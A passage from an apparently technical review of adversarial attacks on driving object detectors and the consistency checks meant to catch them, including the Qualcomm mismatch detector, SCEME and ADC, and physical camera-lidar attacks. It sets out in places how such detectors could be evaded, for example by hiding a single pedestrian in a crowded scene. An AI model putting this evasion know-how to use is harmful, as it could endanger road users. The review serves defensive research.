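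Heavy damage to both tasks can also leave their outputs in disagreement, as Chen and colleagues found with boxes and masks. A detector that looks for disagreement can therefore catch an attack even when the tasks are easy to fool together. It can also miss an attack on tasks that are hard to fool together, if the attacker can still make their outputs agree on a false scene.

A shared encoder may make consistent errors easier to produce. Pulfer and colleagues describe, but do not test, a targeted version of their attack that moves the features to a chosen point. An attacker could target the features of a clean image of an empty road. If the match were close enough, both decoders would receive the features of an ordinary scene, and their outputs should agree as well as they do on clean images. Tramèr and colleagues used the same feature matching against detectors of adversarial images. The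 attack may need a large perturbation, and the edge detector could still find the outline of the missing car.

*Stealthy Multi-Task Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes attacks that degrade one task and preserve the others. An attack used this way should set off a mismatch alarm. But an attacker who can control each task's output separately may also be able to make the outputs agree on the same false scene, as the adversarial manhole cover did with depth and segmentation.

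For a mismatch detector, the relevant correlation is between the gradient that makes the guarded output wrong and the gradient that lowers the alarm score. This correlation can change at each step of the attack because both gradients depend on the current image. A direct test would optimize the attack to make both tasks output the same false scene, increase ε until the attack succeeds, and record how often the detector raises no alarm.

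## Comparing detected boxes with segmented objects: the Qualcomm detector of 2026

An object detector and an instance segmenter both list the objects in an image, so a car that runs both on the same camera image can check one list against the other. Chen and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm built a mismatch detector on this idea. They presented an early version at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025 and published the current one in August 2026. They note that the edge comparison by Klingner and colleagues may miss local attacks, and argue that checking whole objects works wherever the perturbation is.

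### Counting the matches

Two detections match if they have the same label and their intersection over union exceeds a limit such as 0.5. The segmenter outputs a box with each mask, and the check uses only these boxes and the labels, so the shapes of the masks don't matter. Suppose the object detector lists n objects, the segmenter lists m, and c of them match. The score is the harmonic mean of the two matched shares, c/n and c/m, which simplifies to

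C = 2c / (n + m).

With 10 boxes, 8 segmented objects and 7 matches, the shares are 0.70 and 0.875, and the score, their harmonic mean, is 14/18, or 0.78. A harmonic mean is low if either share is low. If an attacked object detector reports 100 boxes that include all 10 of the segmenter's objects, the shares are 0.1 and 1. Their ordinary average would be 0.55, but the harmonic mean is 0.18.

The detector raises an alarm when the score falls below the threshold. The check needs no training and no examples of attacks. It adds very little computation if the car already runs both networks. Chen and colleagues let whoever installs the detector choose the threshold. They note that, for one of their networks, a threshold of 0.75 would cause false alarms and one of 0.2 would miss attacks.

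### Eleven networks and thirty pairs

Networks like these have a backbone, which extracts features from the image, and a head, which turns the features into boxes or masks. Chen and colleagues used six object detectors (three versions each of Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet) and five segmenters (two versions each of Mask R-CNN and GCNet, and one of Mask2Former). Most have a ResNet backbone with 50 or 101 layers, and the others have a transformer backbone, Swin-T or PVTv2. All eleven were fine-tuned on BDD100K.

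They attacked each network on 1,000 BDD100K images, using 40 steps of PGD with an ε of 16, and then ran all the networks on the attacked images. The table gives the mAP of three of the networks.

| Network attacked | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Mask2Former, Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2 | 19.8 | 21.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 1.5 | 9.4 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 0.34 | 0.6 | 7.3 |
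| Faster R-CNN, Swin-T | 18.4 | 10.1 | 7.1 |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 8.8 | 0.01 | 9.7 |
| Mask2Former, Swin-T | 24.7 | 13.4 | 2.8 |

Attacks carried over well between networks with ResNet backbones, even when the heads and tasks differed. Chen and colleagues conclude that the backbone matters more than the head. The two networks with Swin-T backbones fit this pattern less well, since the attack on Mask2Former only lowered the Swin-T version of Faster R-CNN from 31.8 to 22.4. That attack may have been weaker, as it also did less damage to its own target than most of the other attacks did to theirs.

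The six object detectors and five segmenters make 30 pairs. Every pair had an AUROC above 0.85, whichever of its two networks was under attack, and most were above 0.95. The best pairs, which combined Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN with ResNet backbones, reached 0.999.

An AUROC of 0.999 guarantees that the detector catches at least 98% of attacks at a threshold that allows 5% false alarms. Every attack missed at that threshold gets a cleaner score than at least 5% of the clean images, so missing a share q of the attacks puts the AUROC at least 0.05q below 1. Since the AUROC is 0.001 below 1, q is at most 2%.

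But the attack was also very strong. With an ε of 16, it left the object detector with almost no accuracy, which made the output easy to tell from normal output. The AUROC rose with ε, so the Qualcomm detector does worse against subtler attacks. For Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50, an ε of 8 cut the mAP from 30.2 to 4.2, and even an ε of 4 cut it to 18.7, a loss of more than a third.

Chen and colleagues also compare their detector with RobustDet, which modifies an object detector's convolutions so that it keeps working under attack. They report a detection rate of 99.9% for their own method and 19% for RobustDet, but these percentages measure different things. The 19% is the share of attacked images on which RobustDet's output still agreed well enough with the true labels, and finding the right objects in an attacked image is harder than detecting the attack. The differences in size and speed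 are more informative. Their two networks together take up 350 MB and process 20 images a second, while RobustDet takes up 643 MB and processes 11 images a second.

### Why similar networks made the best pair

Chen and colleagues recommend choosing a second network similar to the first, even though an attack on one is then more likely to affect the other. They found that when an attack carries over between similar networks, it makes them fail in different ways. For example, the attack on Faster R-CNN made it report many more false objects than Mask R-CNN did, especially riders and motorcycles. The false objects also differed in size, so few matched, and for some similar pairs the average score fell to zero.

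This is probably only part of the explanation, because a segmenter unaffected by the attack will also disagree with an object detector that the attack has ruined. In an invented scene with 20 real objects, the attacked object detector reports 4 of them and 60 false ones. If the segmenter lists all 20 correctly, the score is 8/84, or 0.10. If the attack also affects the segmenter, which then lists 40 false objects that match nothing, the score is 0. Both scores are low enough to raise the alarm.

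Part of the advantage of similar pairs may come from how they behave on clean images rather than from how they fail. Similar networks extract similar features and agree more often on clean images, which leaves a wider gap between clean and attacked scores. Mask2Former produced many false objects even on clean images, and the clean and attacked scores of its pair with Faster R-CNN were hard to separate.

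Studies of image classifiers also give reason for caution. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) computed attacks on one classifier and recorded whether a second gave the right label, the same wrong label or a different wrong label. When the second classifier was fooled, it usually made the same mistake as the first, and more often when the two were more similar. But different mistakes never disappeared. In one test they made up about 20% of the results even for two networks with the same design and starting weights, and larger perturbations did not reduce them. Waseda and colleagues suggest that an attacked picture of a cat can contain faint patterns typical of both dogs and frogs, and that one network may rely more on the dog patterns and the other on the frog patterns.

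A classifier gives one label per image, while an object detector can report any number of boxes anywhere in the image, so two object detectors have far more ways to disagree. This may be why similar networks disagreed so much in the Qualcomm tests. But this explanation applies only to attacks that create false objects, because a network can report a false object in many ways but can miss a real one in only one way. If a perturbation that hides a pedestrian from one network also works on the other, their lists of objects will agree.

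An attacker who wants to hide something would therefore prefer a similar pair. *AdvSerial* (2026) measured how well printed patches that hide pedestrians carry over between object detectors. A patch designed for YOLOv5 worked on the related YOLOv2 in 87% of cases, but patches designed for YOLO models worked on Faster R-CNN in only 4% to 30%. *Attacking all tasks at once using adversarial examples* (2025) also found that sharing parameters between tasks improves accuracy but makes attacks carry over more easily. The best pair for catching an attack that floods the image with false objects may thus be a poor choice for catching one that removes a single object.

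### An attack that rewards agreement

So far, each attack targeted one network. Chen and colleagues also tried a joint attack, which uses PGD to maximise the sum of the two networks' losses, L_det + L_seg. Their adaptive attack adds a reward for agreement and maximises

βS + (1 − β)(L_det + L_seg),

where S is the cosine similarity between the two networks' raw proposals, the candidate boxes they produce before selecting the final ones. The weight β sets how much agreement counts.

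| Attack | mAP of object detector | mAP of segmenter | Average score C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| Object detector only | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| Segmenter only | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Both | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Both, with a reward for agreement | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The joint attack more than tripled the score, although it was not designed to raise it. One perturbation aimed at both networks probably created some false objects that coincided. Adding a reward for agreement raised the score to 0.52, still far below the clean average.

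With β at 0.995, the AUROC was 0.95, and Chen and colleagues conclude that their defence is effective against the adaptive attack. That is too optimistic. By the same calculation as before, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 could miss every attack at a 5% false alarm rate. Under the more realistic assumption that the clean and attacked scores both follow bell curves of equal width, it would detect about 75% of attacks at that rate.

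The adaptive attack also did far more damage than most attackers need, cutting the object detector's mAP from 29.8 to 1.2. The AUROC fell as β rose, so an attacker willing to do less damage could presumably have lowered the AUROC further by increasing β. Even at a weight of 0.995, a change of 0.01 in S counts only about as much as a change of 2 in the summed losses, which have no upper limit. As with the edge detector, the attack needs testing with higher weights.

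The adaptive test apparently didn't use one of the recommended pairs either. The accuracy figures in the first three rows match those of RetinaNet with the PVTv2 backbone and Mask R-CNN with ResNet-50, which is a quite different backbone. Nobody seems to have tried the adaptive attack on a pair of similar networks. If similar networks tend to make the same mistakes, as Waseda and colleagues found for classifiers, an attacker could find it easier to make both give the same wrong answer.

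### What the attack optimised

The real score has no usable gradient, partly because it counts matches and partly because non-maximum suppression produces the final lists. Both networks first produce many overlapping proposals, and non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident one in each cluster and deletes the rest. Chen and colleagues therefore chose a substitute loss that compares the proposals before suppression.

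Chen and colleagues' substitute may be a poor guide to the real score. They do not explain which numbers go into the cosine similarity, or how they match the proposals of two networks that generate them differently. If the vectors contain the corners of the boxes, the similarity can be perfect even when the boxes don't overlap. For example, a box with corners at (100, 100) and (200, 200) gives the vector (100, 100, 200, 200), and one with corners at (200, 200) and (400, 400) gives (200, 200, 400, 400). The second vector is twice the first, so their cosine similarity is 1, but the boxes touch only at a point. Most proposals also lie on empty background and never reach the final lists, so an attack could end up optimizing for agreement among these. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the loss could be improved.

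Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) faced the same problem with deleted proposals in *ShapeShifter*, an unrelated project on fooling Faster R-CNN with printed stop signs. At each step they ran the network, noted which proposals survived, and treated those as fixed while they calculated the gradient. They found that this approximation worked well enough. An attacker could improve the attack on the Qualcomm detector by doing the same with both Qualcomm networks and pulling together only the boxes that the check will compare.

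It may be simpler still to drop the reward for agreement. The attacker can take the list of objects in the clean image, delete one pedestrian, and call the result y′. The attack then minimises

L_det(x′, y′) + L_seg(x′, y′).

Both losses now have the same target list, so the outputs agree if the attack succeeds. Tramèr and colleagues used a fixed false phrase in this way to defeat the consistency check for speech recognition. In the Qualcomm attacks, by contrast, each network could be wrong about every object in any way, and the reward had to make the two lists agree. Chen and colleagues did not test an attack with a shared false target.

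### One hidden object among twenty

Changing a single object also has a much smaller effect on the score. The figures below are calculated from the formula, not measured in experiments, on the assumption that the two networks agree perfectly before the attack.

In a street with 20 objects, suppose an attacker hides one pedestrian from the segmenter only. The object detector lists 20 objects, the segmenter lists 19, and all 19 match:

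C = 2 × 19 / (20 + 19) = 0.97

If the attacker hides the pedestrian from both networks, both list the same 19 objects and the score is 1.

| Objects in the scene | One hidden from the segmenter only | One hidden from both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | undefined (both lists are empty) |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 1 |

The average score on clean images was 0.91, so a score of 0.97 would look better than normal. The attacker could hide eight of the 20 objects from the segmenter before the score fell to 0.75, a threshold that Chen and colleagues already consider high enough to cause false alarms. Other changes to a single object would not raise the alarm either. A false object in one list gives a score of 40/41, or 0.98, and a wrong label in one list gives 38/40, or 0.95.

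The result hardly changes when the two networks agree imperfectly, as real ones do. If each network lists 22 objects and 20 match, the clean score is 0.91. Hiding one of the matched objects from the segmenter lowers it to 0.88, and hiding it from both leaves it at 0.90. Differences this small would be indistinguishable from the ordinary variation between frames.

The detector is therefore most sensitive on an empty road and least sensitive in a crowded street, where a car is more likely to meet pedestrians. The claim that it works regardless of the perturbation's location holds only if the perturbation changes a large share of the objects. Averaging over the scene also weakened the Huawei monitor and the edge detector.

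### Scoring each object separately

The obvious alternative to averaging is to flag every object that appears in only one list. Qualcomm had already proposed something like this in a December 2023 patent application. According to Prosecution Insights' *Plausibility And Consistency Checkers For Vehicle Apparatus Cameras* (2026), in one claim the system attaches the result of each check to the information about each detected object before passing it to the driving system. Another claim adds a check on whether the depth estimates across an object suit its class, which might expose a flat picture of a car. The US patent office rejected the claims in February 2026 as obvious in light of earlier applications.

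Flagging single unmatched objects would catch the pedestrian hidden only from the segmenter, but it would also produce flags on clean images. With 22 objects in each list and 20 matches, each list contains two unmatched objects, so an ordinary frame would produce four flags, or 80 a second at 20 frames a second. The system could ignore distant objects and those outside the car's path, or wait until an object has been unmatched for several frames. Harmless errors tend to persist, though, because a half-hidden cyclist who is hard to segment in one frame will be just as hard to segment in the next. Waiting would therefore remove fewer false flags than it would if errors were independent between frames, in which case a harmless mismatch with a 9% chance of occurring in each frame would occur in three successive frames only 0.07% of the time.

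The driving system could also treat every object in either list as real. An attacker would then have to hide the pedestrian from both networks, and the car would not need an alarm. But a false object in either list could make the car brake.

None of this helps if the pedestrian is missing from both lists, because there is no object to flag. The car would need other evidence, such as a lidar scan or a record of a pedestrian in the same place a moment earlier.

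### The printed stop sign

Chen and colleagues also tested their mismatch detector on the road. They used the ShapeShifter method to design a stop sign that the object detector would miss, printed it, and drove towards it from 50 metres away in a test car with a front camera. The object detector missed the sign at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmenter still found it, and the mismatch detector raised an alarm. The software ran in real time on a mid-range processor in the car. It logged the alarm but did not pass it to the systems that control the car, so the test does not show how the car would have responded.

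The result is encouraging, but this was an easy case. Chen and colleagues optimised the sign against the object detector alone, and such signs are known to transfer poorly to other models. ShapeShifter optimises a sign over many random backgrounds, sizes and rotations so that it keeps fooling the detector as a car approaches. In a drive-by test in 2018, Faster R-CNN recognised one such sign in only one of 405 video frames, while it recognised an ordinary stop sign beside it in every frame. The *ShapeShifter* experiments also included seven other object detectors. When the attack targeted no particular wrong label, all seven found the stop sign in at least 12 of 15 photographs. But when the sign was designed to be detected as a person, three of the seven found the stop sign in at most four photographs, so some signs do transfer to other models.

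The alarm in the road test also had a different cause from the alarms in the best digital results. In those digital tests, the attack corrupted both outputs and the errors did not match, whereas on the road the segmenter's output was correct. The road test therefore supports pairing two dissimilar networks, so that the attack does not affect the second.

Here too, the score depends on the number of objects in view. If the stop sign was the only object, missing it would cut the score to zero. On a busy street with 19 other objects, missing it would give a score of 0.97 and probably no alarm. Chen and colleagues report neither the score nor the number of objects. They describe only one sign and give no false alarm rate for ordinary driving.

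A harder road test would use a sign optimised against both networks. This only requires adding the segmenter's loss to the optimisation, as Liu and colleagues did in simulation with their car camouflage. The sign would have to work on both networks at the same distances. If the object detector missed it at 25 metres but the segmenter missed it only at 10, their outputs would still differ between those distances.

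## Attacking an object detector and its learned consistency check together: ADC

The edge detector and the Qualcomm detector were attacked by their own designers, who may not have used the best available attack. In *ADC*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) attacked SCEME, the learned consistency check from *Connecting the Dots* that tests whether each detected object suits its surroundings. Several of them had designed SCEME a year earlier. On everyday photographs, their joint attack both fooled the object detector and evaded SCEME in 57% to 86% of attempts, compared with 11% to 39% for an ordinary attack.

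### How SCEME describes an object's surroundings

SCEME protects Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector that first proposes regions of the image that might contain objects and then labels each region. For each region, SCEME starts with the feature vector r that Faster R-CNN uses to classify it. Small networks called gated recurrent units then update r with information from all the other regions and from the whole image. Their gates control how much of r to keep and how much new information to add.

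The description of a region, its context profile, joins r to the values of four gates:

f = [r, g₁, g₂, g₃, g₄]

Li and colleagues trained SCEME's auto-encoders on these profiles, including an extra auto-encoder for background to catch hidden objects. SCEME then checks each region's profile with the auto-encoder for that region's predicted label.

The SCEME experiments used PASCAL VOC (20 classes, with an average of 2.3 objects per photograph) and MS COCO (80 classes, with an average of 7.7). Each attack altered a single object or patch of background, using either small pixel changes or simulated stickers. The table gives the AUROC for auto-encoders that take only r as input and for those that take the full profile.

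| Attack | VOC, r only | VOC, full profile | COCO, r only | COCO, full profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling an object, pixels | 0.866 | 0.938 | 0.901 | 0.959 |
| Hiding an object, pixels | 0.976 | 0.981 | 0.976 | 0.984 |
| Inventing an object, pixels | 0.828 | 0.869 | 0.810 | 0.886 |
| Mislabelling, stickers | 0.947 | 0.973 | 0.972 | 0.989 |
| Hiding, stickers | 0.964 | 0.976 | 0.954 | 0.968 |
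| Inventing, stickers | 0.927 | 0.970 | 0.971 | 0.989 |

Nine of the twelve results for the full profile are above 0.95. Most of this performance comes from r, since the gates add at most 0.08. The vector r contains some context, because deep features draw on much of the image. But an attacker has to change r to change the label, so the attacker already has some control over most of the information SCEME uses.

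In a separate test on 1,000 altered stop signs from COCO, SCEME detected 89% at a 5% false alarm rate and 54% at 0.1%. These rates are per region, not per image. Faster R-CNN proposes hundreds of regions per image, so a system that raises one alarm per image would need a stricter threshold. The Huawei monitor would also need one if it used local scores. Yin and colleagues therefore scored each image by its highest error and chose a threshold at which 10% of clean images triggered a false alarm.

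### The joint objective

The attacker writes down a list of labels C\*, with a false label for the target and the true label for everything else. Let P be the label probabilities from the object detector, fᵢ the profile of region i, and cᵢ its predicted label. A(cᵢ, fᵢ) is the profile that comes out of the auto-encoder for class cᵢ. Ideally, the attacker would minimise

L_cls(P, C\*) + α Σ L_recon(fᵢ, A(cᵢ, fᵢ)),

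with no pixel value changing by more than ε. The first term is low when the object detector gives the labels on the list, and the second when the auto-encoders rebuild every profile well. The weight α balances the two.

Yin and colleagues give two reasons they could not solve this directly. When a region's predicted label changes, SCEME switches to a different auto-encoder, so the second term can jump. The auto-encoders also run separately from the object detector, so no gradient passes from their error back to the pixels.

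An attacker could overcome both obstacles. An attacker who has chosen the false label knows in advance which auto-encoder will apply to the target, and one with white-box access could rewrite the software to join the networks. ADC instead splits the problem into three steps because this was simpler.

### Three steps and a stop sign

The first step changes the label. It is an ordinary attack that minimises L_cls(P, C\*) and ignores SCEME.

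The second step leaves the image alone and looks for features that the auto-encoders rebuild well. It changes the profiles directly, by Δfᵢ, to minimise

Σ L_recon(fᵢ + Δfᵢ, A(cᵢ, fᵢ + Δfᵢ)), with no feature changing by more than 0.1.

The result is a target profile fᵢ\* = fᵢ + Δfᵢ for each region. No image may produce exactly these profiles, so the third step looks for one that comes close and keeps the false label. It changes the image to minimise

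Σ L_reg(fᵢ, fᵢ\*) + β L_cls(P, C\*),

where L_reg measures the distance between the current and target profiles. The total change to the image must stay within ε.

Suppose an attacker wants the detector to label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. In this invented example, a profile has only two numbers. The first rises as the region looks more like a speed limit sign, and the second rises as its surroundings look more like an open road than a junction. The auto-encoder for speed limit signs always returns their typical profile, (0.9, 0.8). The error for each number is half the squared difference between the auto-encoder's input and output, as in SCEME's loss when differences are small, and an error above 0.010 raises the alarm.

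| Stage | Label | Profile | Error | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After step 1 | Speed limit | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.025 | Yes |
| Target from step 2 | – | (0.90, 0.70) | 0.005 | – |
| After step 3 | Speed limit | (0.88, 0.68) | 0.007 | No |

The image never reaches the target profile, but it gets close enough to pass.

The second step finds how the profile should change to lower the error, and the third finds how the pixels should change to move the profile that way. Together, they do roughly what the missing gradient would have done, which the chain rule would compute in the same two parts if the networks were joined.

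Yin and colleagues set ε to 10. They used ten small steps to change the label, but only one to find the target features and one to move the image towards them. If the published settings describe the whole attack, the final step changed no pixel value by more than one level out of 255. Either SCEME's error is extremely sensitive to tiny changes, or the program repeated steps that the paper lists once. Either way, the attack is short, and a longer one might do better.

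### Success on both datasets

The fooling rate is the share of attempts that produced the label the attacker wanted. The bypass rate is the share of those successful attempts that raised no alarm. Their product is the share of all attempts that did both. The ordinary attack uses only the first step.

| Dataset and goal | Ordinary: fooling | Ordinary: bypass | Ordinary: both | ADC: fooling | ADC: bypass | ADC: both |
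|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, mislabelling | 97.0% | 19.9% | 19% | 88.6% | 90.5% | 80% |
| VOC, hiding | 98.6% | 30.1% | 30% | 98.6% | 87.2% | 86% |
| VOC, inventing | 90.5% | 43.6% | 39% | 68.2% | 96.4% | 66% |
| COCO, mislabelling | 93.1% | 11.9% | 11% | 86.9% | 83.7% | 73% |
| COCO, hiding | 97.3% | 11.2% | 11% | 90.8% | 75.5% | 69% |
| COCO, inventing | 78.1% | 19.4% | 15% | 66.4% | 86.1% | 57% |

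The abstract summarises these results as fooling rates over 85% and bypass rates over 80% "in most cases". The exceptions are the fooling rates for invented objects, which are below 70%, and the bypass rate for hidden objects on COCO.

Clean images pass SCEME 90% of the time at this threshold. On VOC, the mislabelling attacks passed about as often as clean images, and the images with invented objects passed more often. Lowering the false alarm rate to 5% would require a higher threshold, which would let more attacks through.

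Evading SCEME usually lowered the attack's fooling rate. For invented objects on VOC, the rate fell from 90.5% to 68.2%, probably because the change that lowered the error also undid some of the false labels. The drop might be smaller if the attack alternated between the two goals for longer, or used orthogonal steps as O-PGD does.

ADC also tended to succeed less often on COCO images with more objects. Yin and colleagues suspect that it is harder to keep many objects consistent at once. A crowded scene helps an attacker against the Qualcomm detector, but SCEME uses the highest error in the image, so averaging over ordinary objects cannot hide a suspicious one.

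When ADC made the object detector label a car as a television, the detector also reported a table in the car park. When ADC made it label a car as a bicycle, it also reported a person on top of the bicycle. The table and the person weren't in the attack's list of labels, but appeared as a side effect of the search for profiles with low errors.

### Attacking through a substitute

In the gray-box test, the attackers trained their own object detector and auto-encoders of the same design on different images from the same collection. They computed the attacks on these substitutes and tried them on the real system. In another test, they had full knowledge but could change only the pixels inside the target's box. The table gives the share of attempts that achieved both goals, again calculated by multiplying the two rates.

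| Dataset and goal | Full knowledge | Through a substitute | Only the target's pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, mislabelling | 80% | 81% | 59% |
| VOC, hiding | 86% | 74% | 79% |
| VOC, inventing | 66% | 66% | 33% |
| COCO, mislabelling | 73% | 64% | 59% |
| COCO, hiding | 69% | 69% | 74% |
| COCO, inventing | 57% | 52% | 39% |

Keeping SCEME's parameters secret gave it almost no protection. In all six gray-box tests, the bypass rate was within two percentage points of the white-box rate. Most of the drop in the attack's success came from the object detector, which was sometimes harder to fool through a substitute. For example, the fooling rate for hiding objects on VOC fell from 98.6% to 85.3%. However, the substitute had the same architecture and was trained on similar photographs, so the tests don't show whether the attack would work against a check with a different design.

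The figures for hiding objects on COCO are less trustworthy than the others because the paper reports the same fooling rate, 90.82%, in all three tests, which may be a copying error.

Limiting the attack to one object roughly halved the success rate for inventing objects on VOC, but made little difference for hiding them. Yin and colleagues explain that removing an object generally leaves the rest of the scene consistent. This matters on the road because a sticker changes only the object it is on, and hiding a pedestrian is more dangerous than inventing one.

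### Which conditions apply to driving checks

Nobody printed these attacks or tested them on driving data. The stop sign detected as a speed limit sign is only an illustration, since neither VOC nor COCO has a class for speed limit signs. The results are little evidence of whether the attacks would work physically. They do show that a learned check can fail against a short attack, under conditions that only partly hold for the other mismatch detectors.

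| Detector | Can the attacker change everything it compares through one image? | Does it share features with the network it guards? | Does its score have a usable gradient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCEME | Yes | Yes | Yes, once the label is fixed |
| Edge detector | Yes | Yes, through the shared encoder | Only through a substitute loss |
| Qualcomm detector | Yes | No | Only through a substitute loss |
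| Huawei monitor | No, the lidar scan stays fixed | No | Yes |
| AION | No, the lidar scan stays fixed | Yes, in the nuScenes version | Yes, except where paths tie |

The edge detector is the closest to SCEME. The targeted attacks on it and on the Qualcomm detector of Chen and colleagues are untested, but they would follow the same logic as ADC. The attacker would choose a consistent false answer and then change the image to produce it.

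In an attack on the Huawei monitor, the clean image's embeddings can serve as the target because they already match the fixed lidar scan. The attacker could therefore skip the second step and keep the monitor's embeddings near their clean values while fooling the object detector. This doesn't work against SCEME, because the false label makes it use a different auto-encoder. Like other gradient attacks on the Huawei monitor, this one is untested.

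### Checks that read only the labels

The Riverside group also built a check that shares no features with the object detector. *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) turns each list of detected objects into a sentence. Each word combines a class with one of nine positions in the image, such as "car, bottom left". A language model, SCENE-BERT, hides one word at a time and estimates its probability given the others. The lowest probability is the image's score.

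SCENE-BERT works with any object detector, but it is less sensitive than SCEME. With Faster R-CNN on VOC, its AUROC was 0.88 for mislabelled objects, 0.74 for hidden ones and 0.88 for invented ones. SCEME's scores on whole images were 0.93, 0.95 and 0.87, respectively. SCENE-BERT's AUROC for hidden objects on COCO was only 0.55, little better than chance, because the remaining objects still made a plausible sentence.

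Yin and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack on SCENE-BERT, but they acknowledge that it misses errors that fit the scene, such as a bus labelled as a car. They argue that such errors are less likely to cause accidents, which is reasonable for a bus labelled as a car but not for a pedestrian the detector misses. An attacker with a copy of SCENE-BERT also wouldn't need its gradient, because a mislabelled object on VOC has only 19 possible false labels. The attacker could score them all and choose one that passes before changing any pixels.

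*Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (Cai, Rane and colleagues, 2022) used this kind of planning against a simpler check, which accepts a list of objects if every pair of labels has appeared together in the training images. An attacker who wants the detector to label a crosswalk as a boat also has to change the label of a nearby stop sign, for example to water, because no training image contains both a boat and a stop sign. Among the labels that would pass the check, the attacker picks those that past attacks produced most easily.

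They planned the attacks on Faster R-CNN and then tried them on three other object detectors whose outputs they had not seen. The table shows the share of 500 VOC images on which the detector gave the target the false label and the list passed the consistency check.

| ε | Labels for the other objects | Faster R-CNN | Three other object detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Chosen at random | 30% | 14–18% |
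| 10 | Chosen to fit | 71% | 23–28% |
| 30 | Chosen at random | 35% | 27–31% |
| 30 | Chosen to fit | 93% | 49–57% |

With random labels, tripling ε hardly helped the attacker on Faster R-CNN, which suggests that the check was stopping most of those attacks. Cai and colleagues assume that the attacker and the defender learn context from the same kind of data, so the success rates may be lower if the two learn different context. Cai and colleagues suggest that defenders keep updating the training data and also consider the size and position of objects.

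Adding object positions to the check does make the attack harder. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *GLOW*, found that an attacker could beat the check on pairs of labels by giving every object the same false label. With an ε of 30, this worked on about 90% of COCO images, but only 18% also had a layout like that of a real photograph. The *GLOW* attack instead takes its false labels from a real photograph with a similar arrangement of objects. This raised the figure only to 20–22%, and the figure was just 2–4% on an object detector the attacker had not used. However, the paper uses the layout requirement to measure the success of attacks, not to detect them, and its main results do not show how many clean images would meet it.

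### Checks that use movement

Other defenders responded by checking more than one frame. Man, Muller and colleagues warn in *That Person Moves Like A Car* that checks on which objects appear together may fail against adaptive attacks. Their defense, PercepGuard, instead checks whether an object's label fits how its bounding box moves and changes shape over time. If the object detector labels a car as a person, the box's wide shape and movement should reveal the error.

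On BDD100K, PercepGuard detected up to 99% of ordinary patch attacks with about 5% false alarms. Adaptive attackers also altered the bounding boxes, such as by making them tall and narrow, which lowered the detection rate to 85.6%. When Man and colleagues then gave the network the car's speed and its speed relative to the other object, the detection rate against adaptive attacks rose to 99% in simulation. In road tests with patches on a screen or from a projector, PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks, some of them adaptive. But it checks only for wrong labels, so it cannot flag an object that the detector never reports.

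The boxes also come from the camera, so one attack on the images can change both the label and the apparent movement. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) addresses this in a check for disguised attack boats near a port. The check compares the camera's label with movement that a radar would measure, although the tests used recorded ship positions in place of radar. An attacker who wants to pass as a pleasure boat must then move like one. The check on how fast a boat approaches flagged 94% to 95% of direct attacks at 15 to 20 knots. Slower boats could escape it, but would need at least 31 minutes to cover six nautical miles. This check and a check on speed alone together raised false alarms on 4.9% of ordinary traffic and 12.3% of pleasure boats.

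### Defences that adaptive attacks failed to break

Several papers report defenses that resisted adaptive attacks better than SCEME did. *VOGUES* compares each tracked object with a reconstruction of its parts and uses another network to check that the parts behave consistently over time. It detected 96.8% of attacks with 3.3% false alarms, and adaptive attacks needed perturbations 30 times stronger than those in earlier work on object trackers. *PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) also reports that its consistency check for driving resists adaptive attacks.

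A failed attack is weaker evidence of robustness when the optimiser may have caused the failure. *X-Detect* (2023), which detects adversarial patches in shops, withstood attacks that used its own parameters because those attacks never converged. When its designers relaxed some of the parameters, the patches partly fooled the object detector, but *X-Detect* still detected at least 92% of them. *AdROD* (2026) protects object detection in driving by looking for disagreement among several generated models. Its designers added a term to the attack that rewarded agreement among the models, but the attack became no stronger. They attribute this to a conflict between hiding the object and making the models respond alike.

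This conflict may be real, but the joint objective against SCEME also looked unsolvable until the attackers split it into steps. A stronger test of *AdROD* would be an attack that first chooses a response all the models could share and then moves the image towards it, instead of adding another term to the loss.

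## One physical object that misleads camera and lidar

An object in the road changes what both camera and lidar record, whereas an attack on the camera image alone leaves the lidar scan accurate. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) designed a traffic cone that differs from an ordinary one only in shape, yet camera and lidar networks both fail to detect it. Because the cone is physically there, the image and the scan show it in the same place, so a mismatch detector that compares the two is unlikely to raise an alarm.

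### One shape for two networks

Changing an object's shape affects both camera and lidar, because it alters the outline and shading in the image and moves the lidar points. A sticker changes the colours in the image but hardly affects the lidar scan.

Cao and colleagues attacked driving systems in which one network reads the image, another reads the scan, and fixed rules combine the two lists of objects. They started with a mesh, a surface made of flat faces that meet at points called vertices, and moved the vertices to minimise

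average over positions t of [ c_cam(t(S)) + c_lidar(t(S)) ] + λ R(S),

with no vertex moving more than ε along any axis. Here S is the altered mesh, and t places it at a random distance and angle. The two c terms are the confidence scores that the networks give the object, and R penalises shapes that are hard to print. An attack counts as successful only if both networks miss the object, so it works whatever rules combine the lists.

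PGD needs the gradient of the confidence scores with respect to the vertices. A differentiable renderer simulates the camera, and a calculation of where each laser beam meets the mesh simulates the lidar. Both simulations use the same mesh and the measured sensor positions, so the simulated image and scan are consistent.

The lidar networks caused a further problem. They do not read the points directly but divide space into cells and summarise each cell, for example by the number of points in it. A point is either inside a cell or outside it, and this yes-or-no value has no usable gradient. Cao and colleagues replaced it with a smooth one. Along one axis, a point at distance u from the centre of a cell of width w counts as

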